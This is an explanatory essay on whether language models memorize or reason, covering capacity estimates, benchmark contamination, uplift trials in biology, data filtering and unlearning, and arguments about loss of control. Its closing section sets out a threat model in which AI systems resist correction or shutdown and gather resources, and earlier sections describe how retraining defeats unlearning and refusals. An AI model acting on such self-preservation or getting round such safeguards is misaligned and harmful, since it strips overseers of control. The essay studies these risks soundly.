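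1,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 3.6 billion bits = 450 megabytes

This estimate is an extrapolation, because the models trained on random tokens had at most 20 million parameters. It may also be too low, since training doesn't always find the most efficient way to store something. Doubling the precision of the parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorization.

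The best entry in Hutter's contest compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 111 megabytes, so 450 megabytes might hold four gigabytes of such text if the model stored nothing else. Developers train models on far more text than that. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that version could memorize on average one bit for every 520 tokens. It must have lost nearly all the exact wording of its training text, though it could still hold some often-repeated passages in full.

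Other researchers have found lower capacities. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Song and Ye (2026) found 0.785 bits per parameter in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*.

| What the model had to memorize | Bits per parameter | Implied capacity of a one-billion-parameter model |
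|---|---|---|
| Random sequences (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 450 MB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times each | 2 | 250 MB |
| Facts seen 100 times each | 1 | 125 MB |
| Random labels (Song and Ye) | 0.785 | 98 MB |

Song and Ye used tiny two-layer models. They gave each model four random tokens and scored it only on a fifth, the label, whereas Morris and colleagues scored every token in a sequence. During training, Song and Ye also switched off random parts of the network and steadily shrank its parameter values, which both discourage memorization. Their figure therefore does not correct the higher one. How much a network memorizes depends on its training as well as its number of parameters.

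Facts take a lot of space to store because a model usually cannot derive one from another. Knowing where one minor politician was born, for example, doesn't help a model work out where another was born. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this property of facts to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, by testing how many facts they can recall. It cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. A method, such as the procedure for multiplication, can take much less space and apply to far more cases.

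### When models stop memorizing

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with ordinary web text, which does have patterns. The models mostly memorized the training set while it was small enough to fit within their capacity. Once it exceeded that capacity, they memorized less of it and began to predict new text better. One explanation is that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

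Morris and colleagues also tested whether the models, given the beginning of a passage, could continue it word for word. With a large enough training set, the models succeeded no more often on passages from their training than on passages they had never seen, so those successes came from generalization. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from the training data, whereas a commercial model may have seen a famous speech thousands of times.

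They call the start of this improvement "grokking". Researchers originally used the word for the long delay between when a network gets its training questions right and when it starts to get new ones right. Song and Ye studied this delay with division in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a prime number such as 113. That prime gives 113 × 112 = 12,656 questions, and the models trained on half of them. Memorizing the answers to that half takes about 43,000 bits, so by Song and Ye's estimate a model with about 55,000 parameters has enough room.

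Models somewhat larger than this got the new questions right without any delay, so models do not generalize only when they run out of room to memorize the answers. Only much larger models memorized first and generalized later. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. Larger models do both faster, but memorizing speeds up more, so beyond a certain size it happens first. Across ten primes, the size at which the two speeds matched predicted very well which primes needed a larger model before the delay appeared, but it typically overestimated the size needed by about 48 per cent.

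These are very small models doing one kind of sum, so the result may not carry over to models trained on trillions of tokens. But it shows that a model with room to memorize its training data may learn the pattern anyway.

### Changing familiar questions

Capacity also can't show whether a model has memorized a particular test. GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,800 school mathematics problems with worked solutions, would take up a quarter of one per cent of the one-billion-parameter model's capacity, assuming 200 words per problem and five bits per word. Researchers can instead make small changes to the questions, which should cause errors in a model that recalls answers but not in one that has learned a general method.

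*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models, including GPT-4, on eleven tasks that kept the reasoning the same but changed an assumption people normally make. In ordinary arithmetic, 36 + 45 is 81. In base 9, which has no digit 9 and where "10" means nine, the sum is 82. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped, and a guitar with retuned strings.

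To check whether models failed because they had misunderstood the new rule, Wu and colleagues added easier questions about the rule itself, such as which number comes after 38 in base 9 (the answer is 40). GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did much worse on the changed tasks than on the originals. In arithmetic, some scores dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When GPT-3.5 wrote programs to draw objects, 99 per cent of the programs for upright drawings ran, but only 62 per cent of those for upside-down drawings did.

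The models also made fewer errors when a rule was more common. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rare. Giving GPT-4 up to sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap in accuracy but didn't close it. However, the models usually did better than chance on the changed tasks, and those that did better on the ordinary version of a task tended to do better on the changed one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

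People would also find base 9 harder than base 10, at least in a hurry. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could manage it with enough time, but they didn't test any people. The models they tested predate reasoning models.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical set of new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The effect was small for the strongest models and negligible for GPT-4o.

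They took the variation between versions as a sign of weak reasoning. One small model's best and worst scores on the 50 sets differed by about 15 percentage points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that chance alone could produce much of this variation. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving any question, its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of four points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18. Chance explains less convincingly why so many models did better on the original questions. Contamination could explain it, although the numbers in the original questions might also have been slightly easier to work with.

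Adding irrelevant information to the problems lowered every model's score, in one case by more than 65 per cent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Some models did no better after seeing eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause.

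A child might also make this mistake, because schoolbooks rarely include irrelevant numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the models, whose training examples probably taught them to subtract the numbers in such remarks. But a good reasoner would notice that small kiwis still count toward the total, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not report how many people would notice this.

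In 2025 Kaixuan Huang and colleagues changed difficult competition problems so that the usual method no longer worked. One such change would be to replace an equation that has a well-known shortcut with a similar-looking one that lacks it. Accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for o1-mini and by 12.9 for a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some models applied the old method without checking that it still fitted. In a sense this is also a failure of recall, because the models recalled the wrong method.

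The 2026 models have done much better on tests with unfamiliar rules, including the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those results make it unlikely that such models can reason only with familiar rules, but the models may still make mistakes like the one about the kiwis.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers at Apple made a broader claim about the limits of reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used puzzles that they could make gradually harder, such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

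Apple researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without extended reasoning. On easy puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well or better and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, both scored zero. Supplying the correct procedure in the question did not prevent this failure. The researchers concluded that reasoning delays a basic limitation but does not remove it.

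*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the tests had failed to separate the ability to reason from the ability to type out an answer. Its human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, which is a reason to check its claims. One that is easy to check concerns a puzzle about getting pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple researchers counted the models' answers as failures.

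The reply also argues that long solutions exceeded the amount of text the models could write. Listing the 32,767 moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, and the models were limited to roughly 64,000. But the 1,023 moves for 10 disks would take only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at around that size. Occasional errors could explain those failures. A solver who gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of completing all 1,023 moves without an error. At 99 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 30,000.

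According to the reply, several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses and probably appears many times in the models' training data. Together, the results suggest that the models had stored the procedure but could not reliably carry it out for a thousand steps without running a program. Most people would also lose their place in such a task, especially without real disks to look at.

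One comparison in the Apple paper bears more directly on recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The Apple researchers suspected that the river puzzle with that many people was rare in the training text. The reply points out that a shorter solution can be harder to find, since the moves in the Tower of Hanoi follow a simple rule while the river puzzle requires searching and backtracking. Both explanations fit the result, and separating them would require puzzles that are equally hard but differ in how common they are in the training text.

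### Stored answers and stored procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for the source of models' answers in their training text. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from that text. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one document had counted for more or less in training.

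One study compared factual questions with three simple mathematical tasks, including finding the slope of a line through two points. For the points (1, 3) and (4, 9), the slope is (9 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 2. If a model recalled such answers, the training documents that most influenced its answers should contain them. If it had learned a procedure, the same documents should help with many different slope problems.

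For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For the mathematical tasks, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. A document that influenced one slope question tended to have a similar influence on others. Many such documents explained a formula or contained a program that used it.

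Ruis and colleagues could search only a small part of the training text, so some mathematical answers may have been in documents outside their sample. But the same limit applied to the factual answers, and they often found those. The study's main limitation is that it used simple tasks and models that came before the large gains from reinforcement learning.

This result may help explain why changed questions are harder for models. Training text contains many explanations and examples of addition in base 10, but few in base 9. A model could learn a procedure from the base 10 text that works for sums it has never seen, but only in base 10. Its skill would then depend on what was common in the training text, even though it had not memorized the answers.

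This finding supports the broad version of the storage account, which counts procedures as stored knowledge. But it doesn't show that reasoning is only storage. A model that has stored the slope formula still has to recognize that a question is about slope, put the right numbers in the right places and avoid using the formula where it doesn't apply. Influence functions can identify the documents a model learned a method from, but not what causes the model to use that method when it applies.

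### Contamination in a programming test

Contamination is hardest to avoid in benchmarks built from public material. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in public software projects. For each fault, a model has to change the program so that it passes a set of tests. The programmers' original repairs are public, so they can end up in training text.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The company found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

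Prior exposure raises scores, while faulty tests lower them. These two faults can also combine. Suppose a test accepts a repair only if a new function has a particular name that the problem never mentions. An excellent programmer would probably fail, but a model that remembered the original repair would pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better recall rather than better programming.

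The audit doesn't show that the models solved most of the problems by recall. A model may have seen a problem before and still had to work it out, just as a programmer may have to work out a repair they read about years ago and forgot. But once researchers know that a model has seen the problems, they can't treat its score as evidence that it can solve programming problems it hasn't seen.

### Problems with no known answer

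A model cannot recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but it can be hard to know whether a problem really is unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions that others are still working on. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. Retrieving them was useful, but it did not show that the model could solve the problems itself.

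In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported a test on 68 open Erdős problems. In a run with a fixed budget, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and three other models solved none. The two solutions show that the model can sometimes do more than recall an answer, unless they turn out to have already been in the literature. The 66 failures don't show much about recall, because mathematicians had not solved those problems either. The model might also have solved more with a larger budget.

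Astra may still have relied heavily on stored methods, as mathematicians do. A new proof often combines known techniques that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. Finding the right combination is close to intelligence under the use account. But the solutions alone don't show how the model found the combination, and a system could try many standard techniques until one worked. It would help to know how many failed attempts each solution took.

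### What people conclude

Some critics conclude that language models only retrieve. Mirzadeh and colleagues hold a moderate version of this view. They think models probably match a question to similar ones in their training data and imitate the steps, which is more than repeating memorized words but less than formal reasoning. Their view explains well why models do better under common rules, why they subtracted the small kiwis, and why contamination matters so much.

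It explains other findings badly. GPT-4o's score barely changed when the questions had new numbers, and the documents that most influenced answers about slopes usually didn't contain those answers. New solutions to open problems are even harder to explain as imitation. Knowing many procedures and combining them to solve a new problem is a large part of what people mean by reasoning, so a critic who replies that the model retrieves and combines procedures can no longer justify the word "only".

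Krakauer and colleagues are also sceptical, but they claim only that language models have impressive capabilities and that their intelligence is unproven. They discuss a well-known result on adding three-digit numbers, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. They say such a jump doesn't show that the larger network organizes its knowledge in a new way, and may partly depend on how researchers score the answers.

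Limited storage capacity can't explain the smallest model's failure. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and a table of their sums would need about 9 million bits, while the model could hold roughly 20 billion. Krakauer and colleagues also accept that there is some evidence of generalization, such as models trained on language that can continue a series of numbers from a changing physical system without further training. Because they want evidence from inside the models, their verdict is compatible with nearly all test results and helps little in predicting which tasks a model will fail.

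Others conclude that models reason, but unevenly. This fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that models good at a familiar task tend to be better at the changed one too. It also fits the fact that some systems solve an open problem in mathematics but fail a simpler one. But almost any result is compatible with uneven reasoning, so this view doesn't by itself explain why models do better in base 16 than in base 11, or why they make a simple error even after seeing eight worked examples of the same question. To explain these results, its defenders have to add that models reason better where their training text gave them more practice, which concedes part of the retrieval view.

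In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that all intelligent beings fit on one scale, with people somewhere in the middle. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, which is a version of the use account. They see no principled way to weigh the many possible goals and environments against one another, so equally reasonable formulas may give the same system very different overall scores.

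Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to have "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They argue that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as people don't consider themselves unintelligent when optical illusions fool them. They also discuss images that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make an image-recognition program give the wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding to consistent features of the images that people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing.

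The same reasoning applies to successes. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, and in people such scores correlate with other abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that we can't assume the same about a machine. They recommend testing many abilities rather than judging overall intelligence from one good or bad result.

This is sensible advice, and their view explains better than the others why a model's failures can be so hard to predict from human experience. It fits less well with the strong correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single combination of scores on five benchmarks accounted for 90 per cent of the differences among 19 models, which would be surprising if intelligence had many loosely related dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could answer that those models had similar training and that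 five benchmarks cover very few of the possible goals.

Teachers have long seen many of the known failures of language models in some of their pupils. Models do worse with rules they have rarely encountered, apply a practised method where it no longer works, and get credit for answers they have seen before.

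## Risk from the knowledge an AI system holds

A language model that could only recall its training text might still be dangerous, even if it never acted on its own. It would need no goals and hardly any reasoning, because a person who wanted to hurt many people could supply both and ask the model for the missing information. Even Block's table of conversations would be a hazard if some of its branches explained how to make a weapon.

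### What the person lacks

The argument has five steps:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm and would try if they knew how.
2. Knowledge is the main thing they lack.
3. An AI system holds that knowledge and would give it to them.
4. They could not get it as easily from anywhere else.
5. So the system makes mass harm more likely.

Developers mostly work on step 3, training models to refuse dangerous requests and screening conversations automatically. Step 4 is doubtful for facts that anyone can find with a search engine. But a model can also collect scattered facts, explain them at the reader's level and answer follow-up questions, which takes some skill in using knowledge as well as a large stock of it.

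Step 2 most needs evidence. A burglar who has five of a safe's six digits gains a lot from learning the sixth, but one who can't get into the building gains nothing. If would-be attackers mostly lack equipment, money, practice or patience, a system that had stored everything ever written on the subject might add very little. Testing the model alone won't settle this, because it doesn't show what people lack. Researchers therefore give some people a model and others only the internet, compare how well they do, and call the difference uplift.

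### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Language models can greatly improve novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert results.

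This supports step 2 for work that people can do on a screen. But making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work, and there is much less evidence about that. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study, a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

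Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the automatic safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to choose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group had produced the results.

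The main measure was whether participants completed the core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), against five with only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. If models really doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

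Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because there were so few successes, they combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after the trial. They estimated that help from a language model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30 per cent of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, about 43 per cent could do it with a language model, but the true figure might be from 22 to 79 per cent. The interval therefore includes no benefit and even a lower chance of success.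 It lies entirely below the interval in the computer-based study, although that study measured accuracy on problems rather than success in a laboratory.

### Tacit knowledge

One possible reason for the gap is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, and a beginner who has read every book on bread may still get it wrong. Tacit knowledge is close to what Ryle meant by "knowing how". A model trained on text can pass on only the part of it that someone has written down, so the model could hold all the written knowledge in a field and still not give a novice what she needs.

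Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

But Hong and colleagues also found evidence against it. Experts had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because it relies on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. This kind of information can be written down, and a model that knew more or reasoned better might not have made those mistakes.

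Participants may also have failed to get the models' best answers. A novice may not notice a bad answer that would prompt an expert to ask a better question. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Zhang reports that models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests the same problem. Asking more often probably wouldn't be enough to fix it, since heavier users in the laboratory trial did no better at growing cells.

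The participants' own reasoning may have mattered too. Among those with only the internet, people who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The estimated association was similar for people with models, but too uncertain to be conclusive. If this pattern is real, people still need fluid intelligence even when they have a knowledgeable assistant.

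These results make step 2 doubtful in its simplest form. Everyone in the trial could search the internet, yet 94 per cent didn't complete the core sequence, so most of them lacked something that online text did not supply. That may only have been time. A modest uplift could still matter if enough people tried, because a single success might do enormous harm.

The trial doesn't show how much 2026 models add. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and later models reason better and can use more tools. People have also had another year to learn how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial may also understate the difficulty of a real attempt, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models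 appears to have come out yet.

### Keeping knowledge out of a model

If a model's stored knowledge is dangerous, the obvious remedy is to store less of it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever downloads it can train it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering a model's training text could keep it from learning dangerous material. A program first approved any document with fewer than two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which was about 92 per cent of documents. A small neural network then classified the rest by whether they were actually about the unwanted subject, since an article on hospital hygiene may use many of the same words. The filtering took less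 than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter used only the word list, without the neural network, and removed every document the list caught, about one in twelve. To measure the result safely, they used biology questions that are related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

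On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop noticeably. They also showed substantial resistance to retraining, for as many as 10,000 rounds of adjustment on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood. That is not a large amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could continue for longer. They think it would be harder to obtain good text to train on, because the harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

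The filter removed stored facts but left the models able to use facts they were given. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer before each question, the filtered models did well. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore find the material again, if it is online. An attacker could search without the model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, but a novice who found the right article might still need help to understand it.

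A capable system might also work out what the filter removed. Filtering should work well for isolated facts, but less well for conclusions that follow from general chemistry or biology. A developer would want to keep that general knowledge because doctors and students need it. The experiments don't show how well filtering would work on a strong reasoner, since the models tested were small and had no training in extended reasoning.

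Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge. Other researchers removed rude and hateful text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model must learn or derive specific information to give a technical answer, but needs no particular information to behave badly.

### Removing knowledge after training

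Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove knowledge from finished models, which they call unlearning. One of the better methods, circuit breaking, adds a small set of trainable parameters to the network. Training adjusts these parameters to keep the network's internal activity the same on harmless text while making its activity on dangerous text as unrelated as possible to what it was before, so that the model can no longer process the dangerous subject coherently.

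The two methods fail in different places:

| What an attacker does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Holds | Holds |
| Retrains the model on unrelated text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Retrains the model on relevant text | Largely holds for 10,000 rounds | Fails much sooner |
| Gives the model a passage with the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Retrains it and gives it the passage | Fails | Fails |

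Circuit breaking soon stopped working after further training, even on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. If the knowledge had been gone, training on unrelated text should not have brought it back. Jain and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that further training usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around what a model can already do, which a little more training can remove. On that view, circuit breaking changes how the model uses its knowledge and leaves most of the stored knowledge intact. This would also explain why circuit breaking works when someone supplies the passage and filtering does not.

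O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information by mixing in rewritten documents. This worked no better than filtering alone and sometimes raised the models' scores, possibly because the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject.

A company that keeps its parameters private has more options, because it can watch what people ask. It could also separate the storage of knowledge from its use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model on filtered text and keeping the sensitive material in a database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers that an anonymous customer would not. This works only if the company checks its users properly and the model can't work out the answers without the database.

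### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, defined in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, covers novel weapons, where the main barrier is a shortage of experts. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

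Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is partly a precaution. Anthropic said in July that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it applies the matching protections anyway, including automatic screening of conversations and security against theft of the parameters. The classification is therefore compatible with the modest uplift in the laboratory trial.

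In its CB-2 assessment, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 shared several weaknesses with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that limit its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic had made its CB-2 judgment of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" (*System Card*, 2026). In June, it had reported in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but fell short of CB-2.

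A model can help a team of experts a great deal without replacing any of them, so the wording of the threshold matters. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording looks more demanding, so a model could conceivably have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

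The difference between CB-1 and CB-2 only loosely matches the difference between recall and invention. CB-1 concerns known weapons, and the methods for making them already exist, so a model could in principle pass them on from memory. Nobody has written down how to make the novel weapons that CB-2 concerns. But helping a novice make a known weapon also takes more than recall, because the model has to work out what went wrong with her last attempt and adapt its advice to the equipment she has. A system could hold every relevant document and still fall short of CB-1 because it used them badly. The models in the laboratory trial had stored plenty of biology and still recommended the wrong supplies.

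CB-2 also depends on stored knowledge, not just invention. A leading specialist has a large stock of knowledge, some of it unpublished or tacit, much as a chess grandmaster has a large stock of patterns. A very inventive model might fail to replace her because it had never learned what she knows from thirty years of failed experiments.

The thresholds also differ in the user they describe, who has basic training in CB-1 and is a well-resourced team in CB-2. Neither threshold clearly covers an expert team that wants help with a known weapon, or a novice with a novel idea. Because novelty and the user both change between the thresholds, a model's results can't show how much of the difference comes from each.

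The weaknesses evaluators have described look more like problems with using knowledge than with storing it. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's independent commentary on that model, relays Anthropic's explanation that Opus 5 checks its own work unproductively and misjudges how much a task requires. It also notes that Opus 5 did slightly better than the stronger Mythos 5 on virology, and suggests that those tests consist of separate steps. A model can apparently be excellent at each step and worse at running the whole project. Better training or a better harness might correct this without adding any biological knowledge, so a measure of stored knowledge would give no warning of the improvement.

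Invention is also harder to test than recall, because nobody can write an answer sheet for a weapon that doesn't exist. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the CB-2 verdict depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test it identified, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026. Human evaluations are slow and expensive, and Anthropic sometimes omits them for models it doesn't consider its most capable.

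Filtering has a similar limit. A developer can remove documents about known weapons from the training text, but a model could still invent a new weapon by reasoning from general science. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove the general science too, which would make the model much less useful to a hospital or a university.

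## Risk from what an AI system can do with its knowledge

Someone who asks a model how to make a weapon already has a goal and will carry out the plan personally. Other arguments about catastrophic risk concern AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people try and fail to stop. In these arguments, a system's knowledge matters only to the extent that the system can act on it, so nearly all of them assume some version of the use account.

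### Intelligence in the arguments for risk

The statistician I. J. Good made one of the earliest arguments about this risk. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the machine the last invention that people need ever make. In the same sentence he added the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but quotations often omit this, as in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He also thought that somebody would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

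Good defines the machine by its performance, not by how much it knows, although it would almost certainly need to learn a lot of chemistry to outdo every chemist. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He made the same argument to a much larger audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. They divide the work of intelligence into prediction, or anticipating what will happen, and steering, or choosing actions to bring about a particular outcome. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other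 kinds of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts share prices and Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate, though neither works much like a brain.

Predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose a system thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent. If developers rewarded it in proportion to *p*, the probability it gave to whatever happened, it would do better by claiming to be certain (an average reward of 0.8) than by reporting 80 per cent (0.68). The penalty −log *p*, which developers use to train language models, removes the incentive to exaggerate. The average penalty is then 0.50 for reporting 80 per cent and 0.93 for reporting 99 per cent. Two good forecasters with the same information will therefore make similar forecasts.

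AI systems with the same knowledge can steer toward different outcomes, just as two equally skilled navigators can agree about every tide and current and still sail to different ports. Training a system to predict better improves its knowledge but doesn't determine which outcomes it will pursue.

### From better steering to loss of control

The argument that superior steering leads to loss of control has roughly these steps:

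1. Developers will build systems that are far better than people at predicting events and steering towards outcomes in most fields.
2. Some of these systems will steer towards outcomes that people don't want.
3. For almost any outcome, it helps a system to keep running, gather resources and prevent interference.
4. Doing so will bring the system into conflict with people, who need some of the same resources and may want to correct it or switch it off.
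5. In such a conflict, the side that is far better at steering will probably win.
6. So people will probably lose control.

Step 2 draws on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about calculating digits of pi. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is good and then want it. Bostrom replies that believing something is good may not be enough to motivate action, and that a stronger desire could override the belief. If recognizing moral truths takes a special faculty, a machine could also lack that faculty and still plan extremely well. Such a machine would be just as effective even if people who think real intelligence includes wisdom refused to call it intelligent.

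The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Step 2 requires more, because it is a prediction that developers will build a system with harmful goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think they will, largely because there is no simple score for whether a system is steering toward what people want.

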